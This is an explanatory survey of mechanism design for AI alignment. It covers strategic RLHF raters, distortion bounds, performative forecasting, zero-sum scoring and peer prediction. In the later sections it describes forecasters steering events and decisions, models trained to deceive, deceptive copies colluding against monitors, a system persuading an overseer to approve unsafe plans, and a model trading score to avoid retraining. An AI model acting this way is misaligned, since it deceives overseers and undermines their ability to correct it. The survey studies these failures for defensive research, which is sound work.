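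He compares reputation systems with cryptography before it had formal definitions. Online services look for suspicious wording or new accounts, and keep their ranking algorithms secret so that nobody can exploit them. Attackers adapt, and he sees no reason to expect the services to win in the long run. He hopes people will one day see such secrecy as they now see early ciphers. The comparison is a good one, and his guarantee is in one respect stronger than most in cryptography because it doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard.

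Christiano did not present this as alignment research. The thesis's introduction and conclusion instead discuss marketplaces and other online services. The closest he comes to alignment is a remark in the abstract that feedback from untrusted users can define a learning system's objectives. In the same year he was lead author on an influential paper about training AI systems from human preferences, where human feedback does define the objective. But the thesis's algorithm can give each user a different recommendation, and each user reports on their own experience, whereas people who rate a language model's answers help decide what everyone else gets.

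### How a rater gains by exaggerating

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))), so an answer that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. The language model is then trained to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single truth.

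If raters want different things, some of them can gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, here called Ann and Ben. Ann cares only about practical advice and Ben only about explanation. The training method estimates what each of them values and picks the answer with the highest combined value.

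| | Practical advice | Explanation | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | True total | Total if Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, A wins. But Ann can pretend to dislike explanation as much as she likes practical advice, which makes A look worthless to her. B then wins, Ann gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets nothing. She can do this through comparisons alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose B over A in 56% of comparisons if she were honest, and she only has to raise that to 68% to exaggerate this much.

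One liar can wipe out almost all the value if the method accepts very strong preferences. Suppose 100 raters each value answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0. Another rater values B at 0.001 and A at 0, but claims to value B at 10.1. B wins by 10.1 to 10, and the true total value falls from 10 to 0.001. Putting all raters on the same scale would prevent this attack but not Ann's. If the squares of each rater's weights had to add up to 1, her false weights would be 0.71 and −0.71, and B would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

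Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results for methods that estimate each rater's values separately. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, but it can also give raters a reason to misreport, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

### The cost of making honesty pay

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, just as no bidder can in a second-price auction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit to raters in the worst case, no matter how much data it has.

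The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If a voting rule can produce three or more winners and nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, then one fixed voter must decide every result. Rules that use chance have only slightly more freedom. They can pick the deciding voter at random, or sometimes restrict the choice to a fixed pair of options.

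The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is random dictatorship, which picks one rater at random and does what that rater wants. Ann has no reason to lie under this rule, because her report matters only if she is picked, and then she gets exactly what she asks for. The average total for Ann and Ben is 0.875, not much worse than 1. But if ten raters each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99, random dictatorship never picks the compromise. Each rater then gets 0.1 on average instead of 0.99.

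Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting the problem. Their method estimates the weight that each rater gives to each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. A median is hard to manipulate. If five raters give brevity weights of −0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.26. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the mean rises to about 20 while the median stays at 0.2.

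This works only if the model can vary every feature independently. In Ann and Ben's case, it would need to be able to write an answer with as much practical advice as Ann wants and as much explanation as Ben wants. The assumption excludes trade-offs between features, which are a common reason for raters to disagree.

With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying. The result falls short of the best possible average by about

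√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. For 100 raters and ten features, each rater would have to make about ten million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1.

The first term also relies on a lemma that the median of many raters' weights is close to their mean, which is false when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters slightly dislike a feature (−0.1) and 40% strongly like it (+1), the mean is 0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters there are. The method would then remove a feature that people want on average. The promised convergence to the best policy therefore needs a further assumption, for example that opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean.

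Other researchers reward honesty directly, often with payments modelled on second-price auctions, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many settings. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for rules under which workers gain more influence or money over time by being honest than by lying, while average regret goes to zero. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims only to limit how much a group can gain by lying.

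### Distortion

Even if everybody is honest, a vote can go badly wrong because it doesn't record how much people care. Distortion measures this loss. It is the closest analogue of the competitive ratio, but the missing information is the strength of people's preferences rather than the future. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), which introduced the measure for alignment methods, defines it as a "competitive ratio".

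Suppose 100 people choose between two answers:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 people | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 49 people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.694 |

The majority chooses A, although B is worth 2.7 times as much on average. If the 51 people valued A at only 0.01 and B at nothing, they would still choose A, and B would be worth 96 times as much. Since their preference could be even weaker, the distortion of majority voting has no upper limit.

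RLHF can do better than this because people don't always choose the answer they like more. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person chooses x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u(x) is how much that person values x on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger β is, the more consistently people choose the answer they value more. If β is about 4.6, a person picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. In the original example, the 51 people would then choose A over B just 61% of the time, while the 49 would almost always choose B, so B would win 68% of comparisons. A would win more than half only if β were above about 39.

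Some distortion is unavoidable, however. Suppose 2.3% of people value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. For β = 4.6, the small group's strong preference balances the large group's weak one, and every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. The data look like coin flips, so no method can tell which answer is a, even though a is worth 2.34 times as much on average as any other. This assumes that each person makes only one comparison. With several from each person, a more elaborate method might detect that some people always choose the same answer.

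### Bounds for RLHF and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a game between two copies of the language model. Each copy is trained to write answers that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, people prefer the model's answers at least half the time over those of any alternative that the training limits allow.

This makes its distortion easy to bound. If U is the average value of a model's answers, then a model x beats a model y with a probability of at most

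1/2 + β(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)), where ℓ = (1/β)(1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2).

Let x be the result of Nash learning and y the best allowed model. Since x wins against y at least half the time, U(x)/4 − ℓU(y) can't be negative, so U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ). This bound equals the unavoidable distortion from the example above, so no method that uses one comparison per person can have a better worst-case guarantee.

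Gölz and colleagues also prove an upper bound for RLHF when there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the original. This bound is the square of the one for Nash learning.

| β | Chance of choosing the worst answer over the best | Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

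For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. The difference can be far greater when training has to stay close to the original model, as it usually does. In one example, β = 10 and one person in 5,000 values answer b at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0.

| Answer | Average value | Comparisons with c that it wins |
|---|---|---|
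| a | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| b | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| c | 0.9998 | – |

If a and b nearly always appear in comparisons with c, the reward model gives b a slightly higher score than a. This matters when the original model almost never writes c, because training can then only choose between a and b. RLHF picks b, even though a is worth 500 times as much. Nash learning instead uses the direct comparisons between a and b, and a wins 73% of them.

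RLHF's distortion in this setting can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways a developer might pair answers for comparison, it has no upper limit. The same results apply to direct preference optimization, a popular variant that skips the reward model, and to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting scores to people's choices in the same way.

These are worst cases, and the one above depends on raters comparing answers that the model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the answers come from the original model. Oko and colleagues replied with a 2026 paper whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nobody has measured distortion in a commercial chatbot. Doing so would require knowing how much each user values each answer.

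The model of human choice matters at least as much. The distortion bounds assume that β is the same for everyone, which would mean that a person who chooses more consistently cares more. But some people may just be more decisive, and others may fake consistency, as Ann did. RLHF and Nash learning use consistency to take account of strong feelings, which also rewards raters for exaggerating them. The bounds assume that nobody exaggerates.

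### Different answers for different groups

Distortion can be low for the whole population even when the result is bad for part of it. If 51% of people want one answer, 49% want the other and both groups care equally, Nash learning always gives the first answer, so the minority never gets what it wants.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the model give different answers to different people, as Christiano's recommendation system does. A chatbot often has some information about its users from their settings or earlier conversations. Given a list of groups, the method achieves the same distortion bound for each group as Nash learning.

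If the groups don't overlap, training on each one separately is enough. But one person may be a student, a parent and a Spanish speaker, and can receive only one answer. Twenty overlapping groups can create about a million combinations, most of them with too few people to learn from. The method instead keeps a separate learner for each group, combines the learners for the current user's groups, and updates them from that user's one comparison. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups need more.

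If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and training can reach it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, the ideal value. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the old bound cannot be improved.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the results. Average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The other test used a language model's made-up ratings of six answers to one question. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing a reply, but the coffee ratings came from real people. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance, so the guarantee doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of.

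### The case for social choice

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) recommends that developers use it when raters disagree. The best argument for this is that developers already use a voting rule, whether or not they chose it deliberately.

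Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, RLHF ranks answers by their Borda score, the share of comparisons that an answer wins against randomly chosen alternatives. This voting rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and critics say that it rewards blandness. Some developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority verdict. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats.

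Knowing the rule makes its weaknesses easier to predict. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The developer then adds B′, a paraphrase of B that all raters recognize as slightly worse. A wins 55% of comparisons against each version of B, so its Borda score, the average of its win rates, is 55%. B wins 45% against A and 100% against B′, so it ranks first with a score of 72.5%. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the ranking may depend on how many copies of each answer the model happened to generate. If raters chose between B and B′ at random, B would score only 47.5% and A would stay ahead.

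Better voting rules don't help if the votes don't reflect real opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them also excludes people who are uncertain for good reasons, so the remaining raters' verdict isn't necessarily better. But the result suggests that careless answers may matter as much as strategic ones.

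### Whether the model pursues the combined preferences

Finding a fair compromise between people's preferences doesn't make a model pursue it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that a reward model can combine preferences well and still produce a badly behaved model. Training can greatly magnify small errors in the reward model's scores. If training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(20r), an error of 0.2 in the score r changes those odds by a factor of about 55.

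The distortion theorems cover only part of the problem. They treat each prompt separately and assume that training finds exactly the policy the method prescribes, but a real network also has to generalise to prompts nobody rated. Social choice theory also takes people's judgements as given, so no voting rule can correct a mistake that all the raters share.

Supporters of social choice can fairly reply that they are working on a different question, which is whose wishes a model should follow when people disagree. Even a perfectly obedient model would face that question with Ann and Ben. But answering it well would not protect against hidden behaviour such as a backdoor.

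## Rewarding AI systems so that truthful answers pay best

Mechanism design can treat an AI system, like a human rater, as a player that might lie. The goal is to find a reward under which the system does best by reporting what it believes. A developer with such a reward wouldn't have to understand the model's weights or judge its answers. But the reward helps only if training produces a model that responds to it as the theory assumes.

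### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has a probability of 70%. If it announces a probability p, its squared error is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. By saying 70%, it expects a loss of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and by claiming certainty it expects a loss of 0.30. For any belief q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecast affects only the first part, which is zero when p = q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best strategy, as it is here. Some natural rules are not proper. If the loss were the distance between forecast and outcome, an honest forecaster would expect to lose 0.42, while one who falsely claimed certainty would expect to lose 0.30.

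Developers already train language models with a strictly proper scoring rule. In the first stage of training, a model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next word of a text. This rewards only honest predictions of the text, so if most people who write about a subject repeat a misconception, the model scores best by predicting it.

### Forecasts that change the event

If announcing p changes the event's probability to f(p), the expected loss becomes

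(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecaster can now reduce the second part by making the event more certain. If a forecast of 100% makes the event happen, that forecast has zero loss.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and the probability of a run becomes

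f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

With squared error, some possible forecasts have these results:

| Forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all honest, because each is accurate once readers have reacted to it. But the system gets the highest reward by forecasting that a run is certain, which makes one almost certain. It could have forecast 10% and left the bank fairly safe.

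Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases of this kind, even when only one forecast would be honest. They also limit how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap between forecast and resulting probability is at most

L × |p − 1/2|,

where L is the most that the probability can move for each point the forecast moves. Suppose L is 0.2, so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability by two, and 70% is the only honest forecast. The best-scoring forecast is then 76.7%, and the resulting probability is 71.3%. With this value of L, the gap can never exceed ten points.

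For yes-or-no events, other scoring rules can make the gap as small as we like, but they have to punish the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, squared error led to an average distance of 0.10 between the two lists of probabilities, about the same as being seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another.

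Another solution is to stop the forecaster from optimising its own influence. A developer could repeatedly record the outcome after a forecast and retrain the model to match it, as if the forecast had not affected the outcome. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Both end up honest, and the training doesn't favour the bank's collapse, but the bank's future depends on the model's arbitrary starting forecast.

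### Forecasts for each possible decision

Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if it hears that many people will fall ill, and this keeps the number of cases low. Otherwise it does nothing and cases rise. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use this example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* to argue for conditional forecasts. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government decides. The condition must include everything through which the forecast affects the outcome.

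But the forecaster can still lie to influence the decision. In an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to squared error, a manager wants to choose the project that is more likely to succeed. Project A succeeds with probability 50% and project B with probability 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses A, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, which is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The lie about A is never tested because the manager doesn't carry out that project.

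Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster if the manager always takes the option that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and offer two remedies. The first ties the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's goals, which somebody must write down. The second scores only an estimate of (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, so that making events more predictable does not improve the score. If two independent events have the same p and the same q, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − q)², where each y is 1 if its event happens and 0 if not. This second remedy suits forecasts about many similar events better than a forecast about one bank. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*,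 constructs a class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the incentive to steer by using two or more forecasters and paying each for being more accurate than the others. With two, each receives the other's loss minus its own, so the payments always add up to zero, as in debate. For each project, the manager believes whichever forecast is more favourable. If both forecasters are honest about B, the possible results are:

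| Forecaster 1 on A | Forecaster 2 on A | Manager chooses | Payment to 1 | Payment to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | A | +0.09 | −0.09 |

A forecaster no longer gains by steering the manager to the more predictable project, because doing so reduces both forecasters' losses equally. The third row isn't stable either, since each forecaster could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager chooses the best action and receives truthful forecasts about it. Conversely, any rule that has this property and treats outcomes alike must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get this property by accident.

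Forecasters have only a weak reason to be honest about actions the manager doesn't take. Hudson shows that the manager can strengthen that reason by choosing at random among acceptable actions. A manager who wants only the best of a million plans can ask the forecasters which half of the list is better, keep that half and repeat until one plan is left, which takes 20 rounds.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained alone learned to push the simulated user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions eventually fell, and the user's benefit stopped growing. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum scoring also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case where they have different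 information to future work. However, the method still worked when random changes to the network made its two forecasts differ.

### Market making

In 2020 Evan Hubinger proposed a similar pairing called market making. One model, the market, predicts what a person will conclude about a question by the end of a discussion. Another, the adversary, earns a reward for arguments that change this prediction. When no further argument changes the prediction, it should match what the person would think after hearing everything relevant.

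The market's prediction influences which argument the adversary tries next, so a far-sighted market could steer the discussion towards a predictable conclusion. Hubinger therefore wants training that makes both models optimize only for the current step. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that prediction markets give nearly honest forecasts when each trader has little weight, but Hubinger's market is a single model. The market is also trained to predict the person's final opinion, so the proposal fails if a persuasive falsehood survives every counterargument.

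### Peer prediction

Scoring rules for forecasts require somebody to observe the outcome, but nobody may ever learn whether a research plan was sound. For such questions, peer prediction rewards an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005.

Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because everyone could always give the same answer. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), earlier work by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed that a mechanism is truthful if it rewards each participant based on a suitable measure of mutual information, which is how much one set of reports reveals about another.

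Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a measure of this kind that needs only counting. Suppose two models label the same answers as right or wrong. We divide the answers into two batches, and for each batch we calculate

(both say "right") × (both say "wrong") − (only the first says "right") × (only the second says "right").

This is the determinant of a table of counts, and the payment is the product of the two determinants. Suppose each batch contains 100 answers, half of them right, and each model judges 80% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. The average counts then give these payments:

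| Reports | Both "right" | Both "wrong" | Disagreements | Determinant | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 34 | 34 | 32 | 900 | 810,000 |
| One honest, one random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always say "right" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One honest, one reverses every judgement | 16 | 16 | 68 | −900 | 810,000 |
| Both say "right" if the answer is long | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 6,250,000 |

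Random and constant reports receive no reward, which removes the incentive to coordinate on uninformative answers. But a model that reverses every judgement gets the same reward as an honest one, because its reports contain the same information. Chen and colleagues' theorem allows for this exception.

The result is worse in the last row, where half the answers are long and both models report only length. They earn almost eight times as much as they would by being honest. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the models' judgements are independent once we know which answers are right. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption natural because the models run separately, but models that learned from similar data may share a preference for long answers without communicating.

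### Peer prediction with a weak expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to free-form answers. Several participating models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. One participant, the source, is scored by how much its answer helps the expert to predict another's:

score = log P(other answer | source's answer) − log P(other answer).

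If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the other participant's answer from 10% to 50%, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.7. Every participant takes a turn as the source for every other. The expert also gets a logarithmic score for the accuracy of its predictions, so it has a reason to be honest too.

If everyone shares the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. If participants all agreed to give the same empty answer, they would score zero because there would be nothing left to predict.

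Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided that there are enough participants and experts. The theorem requires about 1,500 of each when there are four possible answers, disagreement is moderate (both of the theorem's constants equal 1), lying can gain at most 0.1, and confidence is 95%. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For texts of up to about a thousand characters, with the other values unchanged, it is about 1.6 million of each. Their main training experiment used four participants and one expert.

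### Tests on language models

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The questions came from 85 subjects, and training never used the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. Peer prediction had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows only that the method can restore lost accuracy.

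In a separate test, the researchers measured the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They compared peer prediction with asking a model of the same size to judge the answers directly.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
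| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction works better with small experts and becomes misleading with large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone and so learns little from the source, while a weak expert relies on the source and is badly misled if it lies. Peer prediction could therefore help oversee systems stronger than any trusted judge. In their tests, direct judging did worse than chance on deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times.

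The results also vary by subject. Scores averaged within each subject area had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction is therefore least reliable on some of the questions where developers most need an alternative to an answer key.

Chen and colleagues had three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge another model's answers and adjust their judgements to increase their rewards. A majority vote then determined the final judgement. The table compares this method with the best of four others on multiple-choice tests.

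| Test | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on the middle two tests are substantial. But on GPQA, which has four options per question, even the improved result is below the 25% expected from guessing. The method may help models combine information they already have, but it can't add information that none of them has.

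### Running one model many times

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the other participants with repeated runs of the same model. A second system, the critic, decides which answers count as the same. In one version, the developer runs the model twice on one task. If the answers differ, the reward is −1. If they match, the developer runs the model on other random tasks until the same answer appears again, and the reward is the number of those runs minus one.

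A model that gives the same answer to every task gets a reward of zero, because the first new task produces a match. If it instead gives the same answer each time it sees a given task, and four answers are equally common across tasks, its average reward is three. Robertson proves that the average reward equals a standard measure of how much the answers reveal about the task, and that honest reporting is an equilibrium.

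This removes the danger of collusion between participants, but a model that always makes the same mistake about the same task loses no reward. The work is purely theoretical. A related method in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) only needs a critic to judge whether two responses came from the same source, so developers can use it with models whose probabilities they can't see.

### Questions for economists

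The Alignment Project's agenda on economic theory includes research questions about several assumptions behind such mechanisms. One group of questions from UK AISI is about how much useful information a person can get from a system that tries to mislead them. A well-known model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow illustrates the difficulty.

Suppose 30% of an AI system's plans are safe, and an overseer approves a plan only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. A system that wants approval can recommend every safe plan and three sevenths of the unsafe ones. It then recommends 60% of its plans, and half of those are safe, so the overseer approves them all, even if she knows the system's strategy. UK AISI asks whether rules about the form of the system's messages could make it reveal more.

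The institute also asks what to reward when a system's report changes the event it describes, how to stop a monitoring system from colluding with the system it monitors, and whether making a system short-sighted would reduce power-seeking without making it useless. It wants better models of systems with limited reasoning ability, because more capable AI systems may behave neither like today's systems nor like the perfect players of game theory.

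### Trained models and their rewards

The theorems apply to players who choose the strategy with the highest expected reward. A neural network is trained through many small adjustments, and it may have learned something else that happened to score well. This can be an advantage, because ordinary training on past records doesn't reward a forecast for its effect on the world and so may never teach a model to steer events.

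Hudson describes several ways steering could develop anyway. A model might learn to search for forecasts that will score well, or developers might repeatedly keep whichever models score best. A model trained on past events might also learn the goal of scoring well, and pursue it differently once its forecasts have consequences. Hudson's experiment doesn't show how likely any of this is, because Hudson deliberately rewarded the model for influencing the user.

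The peer-prediction experiments also don't show that a model which understands the scoring would be honest because honesty scores higher. In most of their tests, Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to detect lies in models that had never trained for the reward. In the training experiment, the model learned to imitate high-scoring answers, which requires no understanding of the incentive. The results therefore support peer prediction only as a measurement. A model that understood the incentive might even accept a lower score if it wanted to avoid retraining.

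### Collusion between models

Equilibrium guarantees normally cover one player who changes strategy alone. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several participants deceive at once, using four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and an expert of similar size. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The researchers had told these copies to deceive, so the experiment tested how the number of deceptive copies affects scores, not whether models would start to collude by themselves.

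Zero-sum scoring gives better protection, since two forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding. But if two copies of a model shared the goal of bringing about a particular decision, they could coordinate on a false forecast, each score zero and still get the decision. UK AISI asks for a precise definition of the independence that such methods need. Models from different companies may not be independent enough if they were trained on much the same data.

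### The equilibrium that training reaches

Even if a model pursues its reward and doesn't collude, training may settle on an equilibrium other than the truthful one. Chen and colleagues prove that their models converge to truthful reporting, but they assume that each model starts close to it and stays there. They suggest meeting this condition by starting with a model already fine-tuned to be truthful. The theorem therefore explains how honesty could remain stable, but not how to produce it in a dishonest model. Hammond and Adam-Day likewise work with local equilibria, in which no player can gain by switching to another strategy within a limited range, although a very different strategy might bring a higher reward.

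A developer could deal with reversed judgements by including a few questions with known answers. But as with the reporter in the diamond example, answering those questions correctly doesn't guarantee honesty on the others. Models trained on human writing can all predict what a typical person would say, and if they all reported that instead of their own conclusions, their answers would predict each other very well.
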